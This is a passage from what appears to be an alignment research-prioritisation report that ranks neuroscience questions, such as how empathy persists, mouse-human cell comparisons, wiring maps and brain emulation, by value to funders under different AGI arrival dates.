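Published judgements cover only part of this comparison. Byrnes is most confident in the learned predictors, less confident in his explanation of how empathy lasts, and least confident in the specific social circuits. He doesn't know whether a search through brain datasets would find anything useful. He thinks a mouse wiring map is possible "within years, not decades", and that with enough funding even a human one could arrive well before AGI. The date for a human emulation is Schons's optimistic estimate. None of these sources rates the questions by their effect on AI design.

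The two best rows are the question about empathy and the comparison of mouse and human cells.

The empathy question has four plausible answers, each of which would lead to a different design. It depends less than the other questions on AGI being brain-like, because any AI that keeps learning from its own rewards might lose a reaction that brings it no benefit. Engineers could start without animals by building simulated agents with each mechanism and checking which agents keep helping. If two mechanisms worked equally well, researchers wouldn't need to take years to find out which one rats use. The main risk is that researchers don't find the predictor, or learn that rats avoid the harmful lever for a simpler reason, such as disliking the noise their neighbour makes.

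The cell comparison ranks highly because it might cost only one analyst's salary for a year, while the laboratory work on empathy could cost $10 million. If the comparison prevents even one badly chosen mouse experiment, it saves many times its own cost. However, a close match in genes is weak evidence of what the cells compute.

Human emulation is the worst candidate in the table for the 2036 limit. It would have the largest effect on design, but even the optimistic date is more than ten years after that limit, and partial success could speed up AI development without making AI safer.

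The vole comparison would be good science, and researchers might finish it within ten years, but it ranks second worst because it would mostly teach engineers how evolution adjusted something they can adjust themselves. It would be more useful if it showed that voles use separate mechanisms to bond with a partner and to reject strangers. Experiments on voles without oxytocin receptors already suggest they do, but a laboratory could follow up on those experiments without comparing two species.

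### How the ranking changes with AGI's arrival

The next table ranks the rows by value per dollar to an alignment funder, assuming medical funders pay for most of the wiring map.

| Question or project | AGI by 2030 | AGI in the late 2030s | AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why empathy lasts | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mouse and human cell groups | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Learned predictors | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Need for company | 4 | 4 | 7 |
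| Whole-mouse wiring map | too late | 5 | 2 |
| Wish for approval | too late | 6 | 1 |
| Two vole species | too late | 7 | 8 |
| Human emulation | too late | 8 | 6 |

If AGI comes by 2030, only early or partial results would arrive in time. The empathy question still ranks first because engineers could test the rival explanations in simulated agents within months. The cell comparison would finish in 2027 but lose much of its value because the experiments it is meant to guide would finish too late. The question about learned predictors moves up to second because the hunger research already partly answers it. But AGI this soon would probably be developed from today's LLMs, and the value of nearly every question in the table depends heavily on AGI being brain-like. A funder confident in this date should therefore put very little money into any of these questions.

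If AGI comes after 2045, the question about the wish for approval becomes the best one. As a rough guess, the chance of answering it rises fivefold, from 10% by 2036 to 50% by 2050, while the chance for empathy rises only 1.7-fold, from 50% to 85%. Neuroscientists will also probably answer the questions about empathy, predictors and loneliness by then without alignment funding. The approval question needs someone to fund slow preparation, such as developing a behavioural test for marmosets, many years before the main experiment.

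The wiring map rises to second because laboratories would have more than ten years to test the circuits it suggests. Emulation also rises, since Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain would no longer be far too late. An alignment funder still couldn't afford the whole project but could pay for an early step, such as testing whether a fly emulation keeps the fly's drives when it learns something new.
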